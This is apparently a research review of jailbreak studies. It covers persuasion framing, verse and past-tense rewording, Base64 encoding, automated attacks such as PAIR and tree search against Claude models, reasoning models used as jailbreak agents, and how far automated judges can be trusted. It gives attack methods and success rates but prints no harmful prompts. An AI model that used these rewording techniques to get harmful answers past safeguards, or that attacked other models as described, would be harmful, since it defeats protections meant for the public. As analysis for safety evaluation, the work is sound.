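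Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of technique and model, and significantly in 19, so the direction of the effect is hard to doubt. Its size is less certain, because compliance with the control prompts, which contained no persuasion technique, ranged from 19% to 57% for the same models and substances. Incidental differences in format and context thus moved the results by up to 38 points, compared with an average of 16 for persuasion. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of techniques. The result for commitment is also harder to interpret because the conversation already contains a full answer to a similar question, which may make the model more likely to comply for reasons unrelated to consistency.

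The researchers also picked substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. That made differences easier to detect, but it limited the study to borderline requests, so the results are little evidence about requests a model refuses every time. A language model rated the replies as refusals, partial answers or full answers, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two people.

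The effect was smaller than in the 2025 study. Reasoning may have helped, and some reasoning traces identified an attempt at flattery. But the earlier study used a smaller model and a milder request (for an insult), so the two results don't show how much reasoning contributes.

### Verse

In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that models often answer harmful requests written as poems. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI systems escaping control, each ending in an explicit instruction. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine developers, and 62% of the replies were unsafe.

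To test whether this depended on skilled writing, they had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse, with five of their own poems as style examples. The share of unsafe replies rose from 8.1% for the prose to 43.1% for the verse. The figures below are averages over each developer's models.

| Developer | Benchmark prompts in prose | Same prompts in machine-made verse | Hand-written poems |
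|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 92% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 87% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 88% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 6.3% | 62.2% | 80% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 75% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 70% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 30% |

Results differ so much between developers that "universal" is a poor description. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20 hand-written poems and GPT-5 nano to none. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on verse than on prose. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently did something differently in 2025 that reduced much of the weakness to verse, though less of it for the hand-written poems.

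The results for those poems should be treated with more caution than the results for the machine-made ones. Bisconti and colleagues report no success rate for prose versions of the same 20 requests, so part of the 62% could come from the choice of subjects rather than the verse. One table also calls the poems the "Top 20", which may mean they were the best of a larger number.

The judging also has weaknesses. Three open models decided by majority vote whether a reply was unsafe, and all three were also among the models under test. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the verse. The rules counted cooperative engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the reply contained no usable instructions. People checked 600 of about 60,000 replies, or 1%, although the paper elsewhere gives the share as 5%. Bisconti and colleagues call their rates a likely lower bound, but in the same passage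 they acknowledge that judges of this kind tend to overcount unsafe replies. These problems make the absolute rates uncertain, but they would not easily produce a jump from 8% to 43%, since the same judges rated the prose.

The researchers withheld the poems for safety reasons and printed only a harmless example about baking a cake. That was probably right, but it means outsiders cannot check how clear the request is in each poem.

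Some of the same researchers later tested which features of the verse mattered (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*). They used the machine-made poems on one open model, Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe replies to 10% of the prose prompts and 47% of the poems. They then removed devices such as rhyme, metre and alliteration from poems that had worked, and added them to prose that had failed. On average, changing a single device changed the result in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 successful poems into failures, and adding it turned 7 of 30 refused prose prompts into successes. In those seven cases, however, the writer had to replace typical danger words with synonyms to fit the rhyme scheme, and the missing words made the difference. When the researchers put the explicit vocabulary back into poems and took it out of prose, the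 outcomes changed consistently.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for the failures of safety training, and most of these studies refer to them. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. The model answered 3% when asked directly, 22% when also told to begin with eager agreement, and 6% when told to begin with a plain greeting. It answered 25% when given rules against the usual phrases of a refusal, and 0% when those rules were reversed. The effect evidently depended on the content of the added instructions, not just their presence.

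The second explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that a model learns to understand far more kinds of text than its safety training covers, so it can follow requests in forms it hasn't learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4, which could read the code, answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the code. GPT-4's greater ability made it vulnerable to these requests, and Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

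Combining the two ideas produced the strongest attacks. One combination worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4, and for every request at least one of 28 attacks succeeded. The researchers labelled the replies by hand but did not score their accuracy, so some may have been useless. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together.

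Mismatched generalisation fits one past-tense result well. A few hundred examples were enough to restore refusals for requests that were not in the training data, as one would expect if the model had merely lacked examples in that form. R2D2's developers had trained it specifically against GCG suffixes, but it was the easiest of the eight models to attack with the past tense.

But a shortage of examples doesn't explain why the past tense worked better than the future tense, unless the training data happened to contain more future-tense examples. The o1 results suggest another cause. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the summaries of o1's reasoning included statements that a past-tense request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was historical. That looks more like a lenient policy towards history than a failure to recognise the danger. It is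 also puzzling that refusals learned in English carry over to other languages, as other researchers had found, but often not to the past tense, since translation changes far more of the text. Andriushchenko and Flammarion guess that a network represents a sentence and its translation in similar ways but has to represent tenses differently because they differ in meaning.

The evidence suggests that verse works because of its vocabulary. *Intent Laundering* (2026) argues that common safety test sets overuse words with obvious negative associations, and that models may look safe on those tests because they react to the words. This agrees with the rhyme experiment, and with past-tense requests failing most often on topics full of conspicuous words. If refusals depend partly on such cues, any style that avoids them will help an attacker, not just verse. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial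 Tales* (2026) reports similar jailbreaks with folk tales.

The evidence for Wei and colleagues' point about ability is mixed. GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 gave unsafe replies to machine-written verse 1.5%, 3.7% and 6.1% of the time, so the larger models did worse. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the smaller model did worse, at 69% against 55% for the larger one. Differences between developers are many times larger than either gap.

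Persuasion seems closer to competing objectives, since the prompts give a model trained to be helpful more reasons to help. GPT-4 complied more readily than GPT-3.5, perhaps because it was better at following an argument. Meincke and colleagues instead suggest that the model reproduces patterns in its training text, where people defer to experts and favour their relatives, and that later training rewards it for being agreeable. No experiment has yet distinguished between the two explanations.

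The two categories also overlap. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* assigns verse to mismatched generalisation and tales to competing objectives, but adds that both probably operate in each case. Categories this broad can fit almost any successful jailbreak after the fact, so they are less useful for predicting which rewording will work next.

### Whether the reworded request is still the same request

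Suppose a customer asks the bookshop assistant, which must not reveal how a novel ends, how the book's first readers reacted to the last chapter. The assistant could describe angry letters and lukewarm reviews without giving away the plot, which would be a good answer to a fair question. If it instead explained exactly what the readers were angry about, it would reveal the ending, and only then would the rewording have got the customer what a direct request would not.

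The same holds for the past-tense study. If the original request was for knowledge, a detailed account of how people did something contains most of what a set of instructions would. If the request was to produce something, such as a fraudulent message, a historical answer only describes it. To tell these cases apart, a judge has to compare the reply with the original request, not just check whether the reply touches on something dangerous. The gap between judges gives a rough idea of how many cases are doubtful. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 judged the attack successful on 53% of requests, and the stricter Llama-3 judge on 25%.

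Persuasion keeps the request the same but changes what the model is told about the person making it. An answer may be appropriate if a user who claims to be a forensic scientist really is one, but the model usually cannot check. Rewriting a request as verse is supposed to preserve its aim, but Bisconti and colleagues checked only that each machine-generated poem stayed in the same category of harm, not that it made the same request.

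Different people tend to use the two wordings, even when both would draw the same answer. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people who ask for instructions mean harm, but only 2 of every 1,000 who ask the historical question do. Refusing the historical question would then turn away 499 honest users for each person who means harm. That person's share would grow, however, as attackers heard that the historical wording works and started using it.

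People disagree about which requests a model should refuse. Xu and colleagues surveyed users about everyday requests that have both innocent and harmful uses, and many wanted a helpful answer to some of them despite the risk. The same problem arises in software security, where a programmer repairing a flaw and an intruder exploiting it may ask for the same analysis. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* connects the Wharton results with the US government's 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models. That order arose from a reworded coding request and is discussed in its own section below.

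Often the best answer gives the history and the general principle but leaves out quantities and working steps. A model or filter that checks only the question has to predict how much detail the answer will contain. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore suggest checking the output as well, because recognising a harmful reply seems easier than anticipating every question that could lead to one.

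## Requests reworded by another model: the 2026 tests of three Claude models

An attacker can also give a forbidden request to one language model and instruct it to find a wording that a second model will answer. This takes little skill or time. Nicola Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) in Turin, used this approach on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). According to AI4I's *Jailbreaks and frontier models* (2026), the institute published a first version, covering Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, on 15 June 2026. Some months later Franco added Fable 5.1 and had new judges reassess the earlier results.

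The tests used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including malware, fraud and child safety. They had only black-box access to the models, through an ordinary programming interface. A later section describes Fable 5's safeguards and its withdrawal in June 2026.

### Four automated attacks

The attacker was an open Qwen model whose refusals had been removed so that they could not distort the results. The simplest attack using this model is a one-shot version of Zeng and colleagues' persuasion attack from early 2024. The model rewrites the request once and sends it, without using the target's replies to refine it.

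PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Patrick Chao and others introduced in 2023, adds a feedback loop. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies and a scoring model rates how harmful the reply is. The attacker model then reads the refusal and writes a new version. Franco allowed 12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams, or up to 96 prompts per request, and stopped as soon as the scoring model rated an attempt a success.

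TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which Anay Mehrotra and others also introduced in 2023, develops several prompts at once. At each level, the attacker model writes variations of every surviving prompt, and the program drops the weaker ones. In these tests the tree had three levels, with three variations of each prompt and at most four survivors per level, so a search starting from a single prompt could produce at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 candidates.

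The last family consists of six fixed attack templates from h4rm3l, a 2024 toolkit by Doumbouya and others. They include encodings, ciphers and role-play scenarios.

In the results, one attempt is therefore a whole search for PAIR and TAP but a single prompt for persuasion and the templates.

### Success rates by attack and model

An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful. All figures are shares of attempts.

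| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative rewriting (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Only the tree search, persuasion and combined rows compare all three models on the same requests. The PAIR campaigns covered 38 of the 55 subject groups for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, so their PAIR rates are not directly comparable. A software fault stopped the Fable 5 run, and Franco gave up a PAIR campaign against Fable 5.1 because of its cost.

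The combined row averages the success rates of two attacks, so it is lower than the share of requests that an attacker could get answered by trying both. For Fable 5.1, that share is between 8.75%, if persuasion worked only on requests where tree search also worked, and 16.4%, if the two attacks never worked on the same request.

The templates almost never worked, despite nearly 47,000 attempts on each model. Even if every success had been on a different request, Opus 4.8 would have answered only 1.0% of the requests and Fable 5 only 0.2%. Anthropic has evidently dealt with these particular templates, which were well known by 2026.

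A little over half of TAP's successes against both Fable models came at the first step of the tree search, when the attacker model had seen few or no replies. TAP's advantage over persuasion may therefore come more from having several prompts to try than from learning from refusals.

The models also failed on different subjects, which the combined rates don't show. With tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, where 26.7% of attempts succeeded. On those subjects Fable 5 failed three times and Fable 5.1 never did. Fable 5.1's worst subject was psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5's was misinformation, at 21.7%, the highest rate of the three on that subject. Fable 5.1 did best on child safety under tree search, at 5.5%, compared with 10.2% for Fable 5 and 18.6% for Opus 4.8.

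### Why the newest model did worst

Fable 5.1 ranked last, behind Opus 4.8, almost entirely because of persuasive prompts. The judges confirmed 380 more successes against Fable 5.1 than against Opus 4.8, and persuasive prompts accounted for 362 of the difference. Under tree search, the two models differed by only 18 successes in 7,826 attempts.

The comparison with Fable 5 is more complicated because Fable 5 often returned nothing, and an empty reply cannot be harmful. Franco therefore also calculated success rates from only the attempts that drew a reply.

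| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew a reply, both attacks | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search successes among these | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion successes among these | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Dividing the headline rates by the first row would not give these figures, because the models replied to persuasive prompts more often than to tree searches. The rates imply that Fable 5 replied to about 52% of the searches and 61% of the persuasive prompts.

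Among attempts that drew a reply, tree search worked about equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and somewhat better on Fable 5.1. Persuasion worked almost 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasive framing, and that much of Fable 5's lead under tree search came from declining to reply.

That conclusion is uncertain because the replies are not a random sample. Fable 5 may have returned empty replies to the prompts most likely to succeed, in which case 9.74% understates how often it would have failed if it had answered every prompt. A separate filter or a fault in the service that relayed the requests could also have caused the empty replies. An empty reply is useless to an attacker whatever its cause, so the headline rates are the better measure of security, and the conditional rates help to explain them.

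Anthropic's changes between the two Fable releases are unknown. Fable 5.1 may have replied more often because Anthropic tried to reduce unnecessary refusals, which could also have made the model more likely to comply when a request came with a plausible reason. But Fable 5.1 also improved on child safety, so its safety training did not weaken in every area.

### How much the attacker model matters

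Fable 5.1's poor result may be partly due to a change in the model that wrote the attacks. Qwen3-32B wrote those used on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while the newer Qwen3.8-27B wrote those used on Fable 5.1. Hong and colleagues found in matched tests that an attack's success rate varies with the model that helps write it.

Franco gives three reasons to think that the new attacker cannot explain the whole gap. First, the two attackers are similar in size and lineage. Second, a stronger attacker should not have made Fable 5.1 look safer on child safety. Third, a stronger attacker should have raised all success rates by about the same factor, but the rise was large for persuasion and, according to the paper's list of limitations, exactly zero for tree search when empty replies are excluded. The zero figure contradicts the results table, where the tree search rate rose from 9.74% to 12.07%.

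There is also little reason to expect a better attacker to have the same effect across attack methods and topics. Persuasion gives the attacker model only one chance, so the quality of its writing matters most there. In a tree search, a weaker writer can make up for a poor first prompt with later attempts. The improvement on child safety could reflect targeted training by Anthropic that outweighed the effect of a better attacker. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

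The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 avoids the problem because both faced the same attacker. Among attempts that drew a reply, tree search attacks succeeded at nearly equal rates against the two models, while persuasion succeeded more than four times as often against Opus 4.8. These two models therefore differ more under persuasion than under search, even if the size of Fable 5.1's decline is uncertain.

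How often an attack succeeds can depend heavily on the attacker model. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, *Nature Communications*, 2026) tested four reasoning models as attackers, using 70 harmful requests. Each attacker received general instructions on persuasion and held ten-turn conversations with nine target models. Judge models scored every reply for harm on a scale up to 5. DeepSeek-R1 drew a reply with the top score from at least one target on 90% of the requests, and Grok 3 Mini on 87%. Qwen3 235B reached only 13%, partly because it kept revealing its tactics to the target or lost track of its role as attacker.

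The study's best-known figure is an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that on 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a top-scoring reply at some point. If each pairing had an independent 10% chance of success on a request, at least one would succeed about 98% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁶). The rates for individual targets are more informative. The share of requests on which at least one of the four attackers succeeded ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o at 61%.

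A control experiment confirmed that the conversations mattered. When the researchers sent the requests directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to only about 4% of them. The evidence that the attacker has to be a reasoning model is weaker. Hagendorff and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, as the attacker on some of the requests. Four of 900 replies (0.4%) received the top score, compared with 2.3% to 7.9% of replies in the main experiment, depending on the subject. R1's 90% is not comparable because it counts requests rather than replies. However, DeepSeek-V3 achieved a higher average harm score (0.89) than Qwen3 235B (0.55), which does reason. This suggests that reasoning probably helps an attacker but is clearly not enough on its own.

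Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at breaking other models' safeguards. Their attackers were ordinary commercial or open models with their safety training in place, unlike the modified Qwen models in Franco's tests. Their targets were also older than Franco's, so the two studies do not show whether models' defenses are improving faster than their attackers.

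### From a flagged reply to a confirmed success

During an attack, a fast scoring model rated each reply, and the search used these ratings to choose its next step. Five judge models from different companies then read the flagged replies, and Franco counted only the successes they confirmed. For PAIR on Opus 4.8, the judges confirmed 333 successes, only 15.5% of the replies the scorer had flagged. The scorer must therefore have flagged about 2,150 of the 4,346 attempts, so relying on it alone would have given a success rate of about 49% instead of 7.7%.

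The same calculation for the other campaigns gives:

| Attack and target | Flagged by the first scorer | Confirmed by at least four judges |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Opus 4.8 | 49% | 7.7% |
| PAIR, Fable 5 | 16% | 4.7% |
| Tree search, Opus 4.8 | 16% | 8.5% |
| Tree search, Fable 5 | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| Tree search, Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion, Opus 4.8 | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Persuasion, Fable 5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
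| Persuasion, Fable 5.1 | 10.6% | 7.6% |

PAIR probably produces so many false successes because it gives the scorer up to 96 chances to make a mistake and stops at the first reply the scorer accepts. The search therefore partly selects for replies that the scorer wrongly accepts. Stopping early can also hide real successes. About 1,800 of the PAIR searches on Opus 4.8, or 42%, produced a flagged reply that the judges then rejected, and some of these searches might have succeeded if they had continued. The 7.7% is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount.

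The judges saw only the replies that the first scorer had flagged, so they could correct false positives but not false negatives. In the tree search against Fable 5.1, the attacker model itself did the scoring, and the judges confirmed 94% of the replies it flagged, compared with 54% and 60% in the other two tree searches. The higher share may mean that the attacker model flagged only the clearest cases and missed many others. If so, the reported tree-search rate could understate the true rate more for Fable 5.1 than for the older models.

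The number of judges who have to agree changes the ranking as well as the rates. These are the combined results for tree search and persuasion:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

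Fable 5 does best under every rule, but Opus 4.8 does worst if one or two votes are enough. The last row depends heavily on one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rated 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four rated 58% to 67% of them harmful. Four votes therefore usually meant that every judge except Gemini agreed.

Changing the judges alone can change the success counts, as the first version of Franco's paper shows. That version used three judges and required two votes for a success. It counted 901 successes (11.51%) from tree searches on Opus 4.8, while the later panel confirmed 667 from the same number of searches. The rate for child safety was 27.6% with the original judges and 18.6% with the later panel. One of the original judges had approved 99% to 100% of the replies it reviewed, so one vote from either of the others was enough. The later panel was not stricter everywhere,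 since it raised the PAIR count on Fable 5 from 162 to 177.

Chance variation is small compared with these shifts. For a rate of 8.19% in 15,652 attempts, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points. A larger sample would do little to resolve the doubts about the attacker, the scorer and the judges.

### How often judges are wrong

If π is the true success rate, a judge reports

measured rate = π × (share of harmful replies flagged) + (1 − π) × (share of harmless replies flagged)

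Suppose a judge flags 95% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones. If 50% of replies are harmful, the errors cancel and the measured rate is also 50%. If only 1% are harmful, the measured rate is 5.9%, and five out of six flagged replies are harmless. A judge that worked well on the weak models of 2023 can therefore give badly misleading results for a model that seldom fails.

Benchmarks such as HarmBench (2024) were meant to make results comparable by using the same requests and the same judge each time. StrongREJECT, from the same year, gives refusals a score of zero and grades other replies on how specific and convincing they are, so an agreeable but empty answer scores low.

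*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with majority human verdicts on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation data. It reports precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful, and recall, the share of harmful replies that the judge flagged. A dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it caught nearly all the harmful replies but also flagged some harmless ones. On these replies, it would overstate the attack success rate by about 17% (0.974 / 0.835 ≈ 1.17). Three general chat models acting as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but recall between only 0.06 and 0.65.

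The chat models were also easy to mislead. Harmless-looking framing around an unchanged harmful text reversed their verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, and a single sentence of refusal at the start did so in 39% to 88%. Some real replies have this form. Franco read a random sample of persuasion successes against Fable 5.1 on which all five judges had agreed, and about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational purpose before supplying what the request had asked for. The judges got these right, but the sample cannot show how many similar replies they missed. Nobody has checked the confirmed successes of the three main attacks by hand on a large scale.

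Other comparisons also find HarmBench's classifier fairly good but far from perfect. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the classifier agreed with human labels on 82% of replies in one setting and 90% in another, more often than the three other judges tested. After correction for chance agreement, its scores were 0.64 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns, two recent safety classifiers gave success rates that differed by about 30% on both DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

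Hong and colleagues reran HarmBench's classifier on the same stored replies and found that the results depended on which description of the forbidden behaviour it received. They also found that a low success rate can simply mean that the target model failed to carry out a disguised request, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and requests encoded in Base64.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) goes further, arguing that measured success can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It proposes replacing the single open question of whether a reply is harmful with a series of simpler tasks involving decoy requests. The method is designed to count fewer failed attacks as successes, even though it misses some real successes. So far its tests cover only small models, and an attacker who optimised against the new judge might fool it too.

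Even with better judges, researchers would still have to decide what counts as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues note that some benchmarks treat reproducing copyrighted text as a safety failure, even for models whose developers never trained them to avoid it. The overall score then mixes a model's resistance to attack with its developer's policy. The tests of the Claude models have the same problem, because about a fifth of the requests belong to a category that includes medical, legal and financial advice. Schwinn and colleagues recommend measuring specific kinds of harm separately, and the breakdown by subject partly does this.

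### Comparing models from different developers

The three-model study covers one developer, so it cannot show whether the Claude models are unusually strong or weak. Other studies have tested other developers' models, but Chouldechova and colleagues explain why the results are hard to combine. In their account, what a success rate measures depends on what counts as success, which requests the test draws from and what the attacker may do. Comparing rates from studies that differ in these respects is like comparing the three-year survival of patients on one drug with the two-year survival of patients on another. Using larger samples would not solve this problem, although it would make each estimate more precise.

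Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three attacks had success rates of 100%, 99.6% and 99.6%. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of a person's time. The quickest was a fixed prompt published for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged.

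DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reported failure rate was more than ten times that of any of the Claude models, but the two tests measured different things. Struppek and colleagues looked for prepared attacks that would work on almost any request, while Franco measured how often automatic methods succeeded on average. The FAR.AI article also gives neither the number of requests nor the method of judging. The difference is so large that the Claude models are very probably more resistant, but the tests don't support a precise ratio. The DeepSeek result also limits Franco's claim that fixed templates are no longer viable against frontier models. Two Claude models resisted six of them, but a fixed prompt still defeated another developer's leading model.

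In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report dated 27 May, Conley and Chang (2026) ran the same tests on 15 closed models from five developers. They gave each model 2,006 prompts that were each judged on a single reply, as in HarmBench and other widely used benchmarks. They also ran 6,986 attacks in total in which the attacker could adapt over several turns.

| Model | One prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
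| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Nova 2 Lite had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models over several turns but one of the higher rates for single prompts. One likely reason the attacker did worse with more turns is that the two tests used different sets of prompts. The two rows for Grok are a cleaner comparison, because the same model took the same tests with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on halved its failures over several turns.

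The Cisco figures share some of the weaknesses described above. Conley and Chang did not recheck the success labels, which came from an existing process, and the prompts are deliberately difficult and do not represent ordinary use. They also tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product might add. All five Claude models in the report had attack success rates between 11% and 16% over several turns. These are higher than the rates for the newer Claude models under tree search, but the requests, attackers and judges all differed, so the gap is not evidence of progress.

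Success rates like these are easily quoted without their context. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026) that Cisco researchers had drawn information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline added that success rates "hit 88%". That matches the highest figure in the May report, which was for Grok with reasoning switched off and covered every subject in the test. If the number came from there, it isn't specific to biological weapons and doesn't describe any of the three chatbots in the story.

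Measuring how much a successful attack costs avoids some of these problems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which FAR.AI published in July, compares four models on chemical, biological and cyber threats, among others. An automatic program combined known jailbreak techniques to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests. FAR.AI required it to work on more than three quarters of the requests in a subject. Finding one that worked in every subject cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

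This is compatible with the 426 confirmed successes that tree search and persuasion had against Fable 5. Most of them relied on a wording found for a single request, so an attacker would have to search again for the next one. Successes were also rare in the areas FAR.AI tested most closely. In cybersecurity, tree search worked on 0.6% of the requests to Fable 5 and persuasion on none. The dollar estimates assume an attacker with little expertise who relies on FAR.AI's program. For some models, an expert who refined the attacks found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

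## Harmless questions in other words: how much ordinary answers change

Rewording can also change a model's answer to a harmless question. A user asks about a tax rule or an arithmetic problem once, in whatever words come to mind, and usually cannot know whether another phrasing would have changed the answer.

### Average and consistent accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in five wordings with the same meaning, and gets 90 right in each wording, though not necessarily the same 90. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its consistent accuracy, the share of questions it gets right in all five wordings, can range from 50% to 90%. Consistent accuracy is 90% if the model misses the same ten questions each time. It is 50% if the model misses a different ten questions in each wording, because 50 questions then have one miss each. If the errors are independent, it is about 59% (0.9⁵).

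In general, for k wordings with accuracy a on each,

max(0, 1 − k(1 − a)) ≤ consistent accuracy ≤ a

and independent errors give a^k.

A model scores 90% in all three cases on a benchmark with one wording per question. That score is a fair estimate of how often users get a correct answer if the benchmark's wording is typical of theirs. But it cannot show whether the model lacks the answers to ten questions or can answer all 100 but fails on some phrasings of half of them. Asking again in other words would not help a user in the first situation, but in the second, the two answers would disagree whenever one of them was wrong.

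If a model answers each wording of a question correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its consistent accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly in every wording, is 35% with ten wordings and 12% with 20. Consistent accuracy is therefore not comparable between tests that use different numbers of wordings.

### Tests from 2023 and 2024

The best-known early figure comes from Sclar and others (2023), who compared prompts that differed only in formatting. The largest accuracy gap they found between formats with the same meaning was 76 percentage points, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts, but this gap was not typical. PromptRobust, a 2023 benchmark, used adversarial edits to prompts, so it is closer to a worst-case test than to a sample of what users type.

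Mizrahi and others later tested paraphrases, evaluating 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that the choice of paraphrase changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Lunardi and others found lower scores on paraphrased benchmark questions, but the rankings stayed largely the same. Larger models were not necessarily more consistent. In the tests by Cao and colleagues described in the first section, the standard deviation across wordings rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter version, even though the average score improved.

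GSM-Symbolic (2024) changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and sometimes added an irrelevant clause. These small changes caused large differences in performance. However, new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so a wrong answer does not prove that the model misread the problem.

### Stable scores and unstable answers

*Same Question, Different Answers* tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks discarded any that seemed to change the meaning. The models always generated the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the differences. These are some of the results on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems:

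| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy over all wordings | Questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 89.2% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.2% | 88.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.2% | 87.0% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.8% | 71.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 62.7% | 58.3% | 47.6% |

The last column puts bounds on consistent accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording. GPT-4.1 had conflicting results on 15.1% of questions, so its consistent accuracy is at most 84.9%. It answered 94.0% correctly in the original wording, and at most 15.1% of all questions can be right in that wording but wrong in another, so its consistent accuracy is at least 78.9%. The single-wording score is therefore 9 to 15 points higher than GPT-4.1's consistent accuracy.

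Scores can even stay the same while many answers change. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote across all wordings. Yet for 23.1% of the questions, the result on the original wording differed from the majority result. Gains and losses had cancelled out. (Some of these changes may have been between a wrong answer and no answer, which the test counted as different results.)

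All 13 models did worse on the reworded GSM8K problems than on the originals, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. If wording only added noise, some models should have improved. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen the original wordings in training. Faulty paraphrases may also explain part of the drop. People who checked about 1,250 question pairs agreed that both versions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the question set.

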